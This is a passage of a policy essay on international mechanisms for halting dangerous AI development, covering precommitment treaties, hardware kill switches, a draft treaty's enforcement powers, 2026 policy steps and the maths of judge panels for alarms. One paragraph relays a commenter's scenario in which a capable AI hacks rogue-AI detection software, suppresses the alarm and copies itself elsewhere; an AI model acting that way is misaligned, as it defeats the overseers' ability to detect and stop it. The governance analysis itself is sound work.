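In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later looked at supplementing the Security Council with commitments that states make in advance. A state that agrees to such a regime consents to intervention on its own territory, and no Council vote can supply that consent. The African Union has a rule of this kind in its founding treaty, adopted in 2000, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity.

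A precommitment about AI would be easiest to accept before anyone knew whose company would cause the emergency. The United States and China might each agree that work at its own laboratories could be halted, in return for the power to halt work at the other's. Such an agreement would be actual consent, at least by governments. It would not bind states that stayed out, and a government that expected to be far ahead would have less reason to sign.

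### Who should hold the switch

An agreement to stop a launch needs someone able to carry it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch wants humanity, but not the laboratories building AGI, to have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency. His examples of emergencies are an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible nation building one unsafely. He favours electromagnetic pulse devices over explosives because they would do less harm to their surroundings.

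His main reason, discussed above, is that such plans frighten other laboratories and make them hurry. He also expects that once the planners have the power, their staff will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before a competitor can shut them down or defend itself, and that it will be hard to stop them from doing something rash. A fire brigade doesn't face this pressure because it doesn't compete with the owners of burning houses.

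One commenter replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of the alternative. He thought that aiming to act alone made success "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely, even after allowing for other people's reactions. He gave no evidence for the figure, but it is fair to ask for a comparison, since a switch can't stop anything if governments never agree to build it.

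Critch's distinction also doesn't specify who "humanity" is, and some organization has to hold the devices. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines several states and companies installing them in different jurisdictions. If each government controls the devices on its own territory, none can attack another with them. But one of the emergencies he had in mind was a project run by an irresponsible government, and that government won't use the devices on its own project. Foreign control would solve that problem and require the kind of precommitment just described.

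An automatic switch would avoid some arguments about who decides, but commenters on the same post raised two problems. One asked how often the system would mistake ordinary computing for a rogue AI, and what would happen if a system in America fired at a target in Russia or China. Another argued that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, so a capable AI could probably hack it. The AI would only need to suppress the alarm long enough to copy itself somewhere safe. Both problems are good reasons to have people confirm an alarm and to keep a way of stopping a data centre without software, such as cutting its power.

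### The draft treaty's enforcement powers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues of MIRI is the most detailed attempt to write these powers down for AI. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities, and its head could tighten the limits at once for thirty days. Keeping the tighter limits for longer would require the agreement of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China.

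These powers are fairly modest, and they apply to people whose governments have accepted them. They also give laboratory staff who are worried about a rival a better option. An engineer with evidence against the rival could report it through a confidential channel, and member states would have to protect her from retaliation and offer her asylum. If the Council agreed to an inspection, suspected sites would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

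Force comes under a separate article on "Protective Actions". Here is how it deals with the six matters:

| Matter | The draft's answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | Any member state | The most alarmed member can act alone |
| Evidence | "Credible evidence" of prohibited work towards superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to do it | Nobody else has to check it first |
| Permitted means | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military action, if necessary and proportionate | In an emergency, the actor can skip sanctions and appeals |
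| Duration | Until the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the assets are surrendered or destroyed, or the actor decides that the threat is over | No fixed expiry date |
| Review | The Executive Council, afterwards | The United States and China could apparently block findings against themselves |
| Compensation | None mentioned | Victims of a mistake bear their own losses |

The first weakness brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each of fifty member states had an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that some project justified force, the chance that at least one would reach that conclusion would be about 39%. Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, which removes one reason a state might hesitate.

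Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They think stating the power openly makes deterrence more effective and lets the treaty limit abuse. The draft requires a public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, and it forbids annexation and regime change. These limits are useful, but the treaty could keep them and also set a stricter condition for using force. For example, it could require two other members to examine the evidence first, except where a launch was only hours away.

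The article also applies to non-members, which the drafters justify by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. As the previous section showed, lawyers disagree about whether that right covers even an attack that is about to happen. States can't expand the right against outsiders by signing a treaty among themselves, because the Charter prevails over their other agreements. A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision, and it could still be a target afterwards.

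### Keeping the ability to stop

Authorizing an action in advance only helps if someone can still carry it out when the time comes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Its plan relies on controlling the training of models, because training is much easier to detect than the use of a trained model. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, somebody can copy its files, and there is no known way to prove to other states that every copy has been deleted.

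Control over training also weakens as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A system that now needs ten times the draft treaty's limit would meet it after about two years at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one. The treaty would restrict research to slow this progress, but would be unlikely to stop it entirely. Any permission defined by a fixed amount of computation would therefore need regular revision.

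He concludes that governments should act early because they can't tell in advance which step they won't be able to reverse. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production in a few countries, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, and building trust between the United States and China. He says these measures would not themselves halt AI development and would cost relatively little now.

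Barnett works at the institute that produced the draft treaty, so his agreement with it isn't independent support. He also says little about abuse, though a government that knows where every large computer is and what it is running could use that knowledge against political opponents or foreign competitors. Still, preparing in this way is easier to defend than preparing a pivotal act, because a legislature can approve the measures in public and decide later whether to use them.

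### What exists in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to having a legal power to stop AI development. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and fine a company that refuses. These powers could keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but they don't let the Commission stop a training run in California or China.

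American companies and officials have mostly made promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. No court can enforce it. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord...* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police."

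Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A warning through this channel might persuade either government to stop one of its own companies, but the announcement doesn't give either country the right to stop the other's companies.

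None of these arrangements authorizes force, and only the European one includes a legal power to stop anything. The Security Council could authorize force under its general powers, but the United States and China can each veto it. More ambitious plans remain proposals. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes one from the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, for a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

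### How many judges an alarm needs

Suppose an international body has the power to stop a launch, and one alarm in 20 is real. A judge recognizes 90% of the real alarms but also believes 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, she acts on 45 of the 50 real ones and 95 of the 950 false ones, so only 32% of her actions are warranted. The table compares her with panels of three equally good judges whose errors are independent.

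| Rule for acting | Real alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Actions that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% | 16% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 65% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 97% |

A panel that requires two votes out of three misses fewer real alarms than a single judge and acts on fewer false ones. If each judge has a veto, nearly every action taken is warranted, but more than a quarter of the lethal systems get through. If any judge can act alone, as the draft treaty lets its members do, fewer lethal systems get through, but more of the actions taken are unwarranted.

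The panel's advantage depends on speed. If more than about 7% of the lethal systems launch while the judges are deliberating, the panel will stop fewer of them than one judge who decides at once. The advantage also depends on the judges' independence, because three judges who all rely on the same test are no better than one.

A captured judge can do more damage. Suppose one of the three works for a company that wants its competitors stopped, and always votes to act. A false alarm then succeeds if either honest judge makes a mistake, and the share of actions that are warranted falls from 65% to about 22%, which is lower than with a single judge. If the third judge instead protects the accused company and always votes against action, the other two must both vote to act, and the panel misses 19% of real alarms.

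The body can recover some speed by using different rules for small and large measures. Any one judge could pause the launch for two weeks, and two of the three would have to agree to extend the pause. Out of 1,000 alarms, about 307 would lead to a pause and 75 to an extension. The body would respond immediately to nearly all the real threats, but about 257 of the pauses would be needless. If each needless pause cost a company $10 million, compensating them all would take about $2.6 billion, which the industry could pay into a fund beforehand. A worldwide shutdown would need a much wider vote, because no fund could repay everyone for a mistake of that size.
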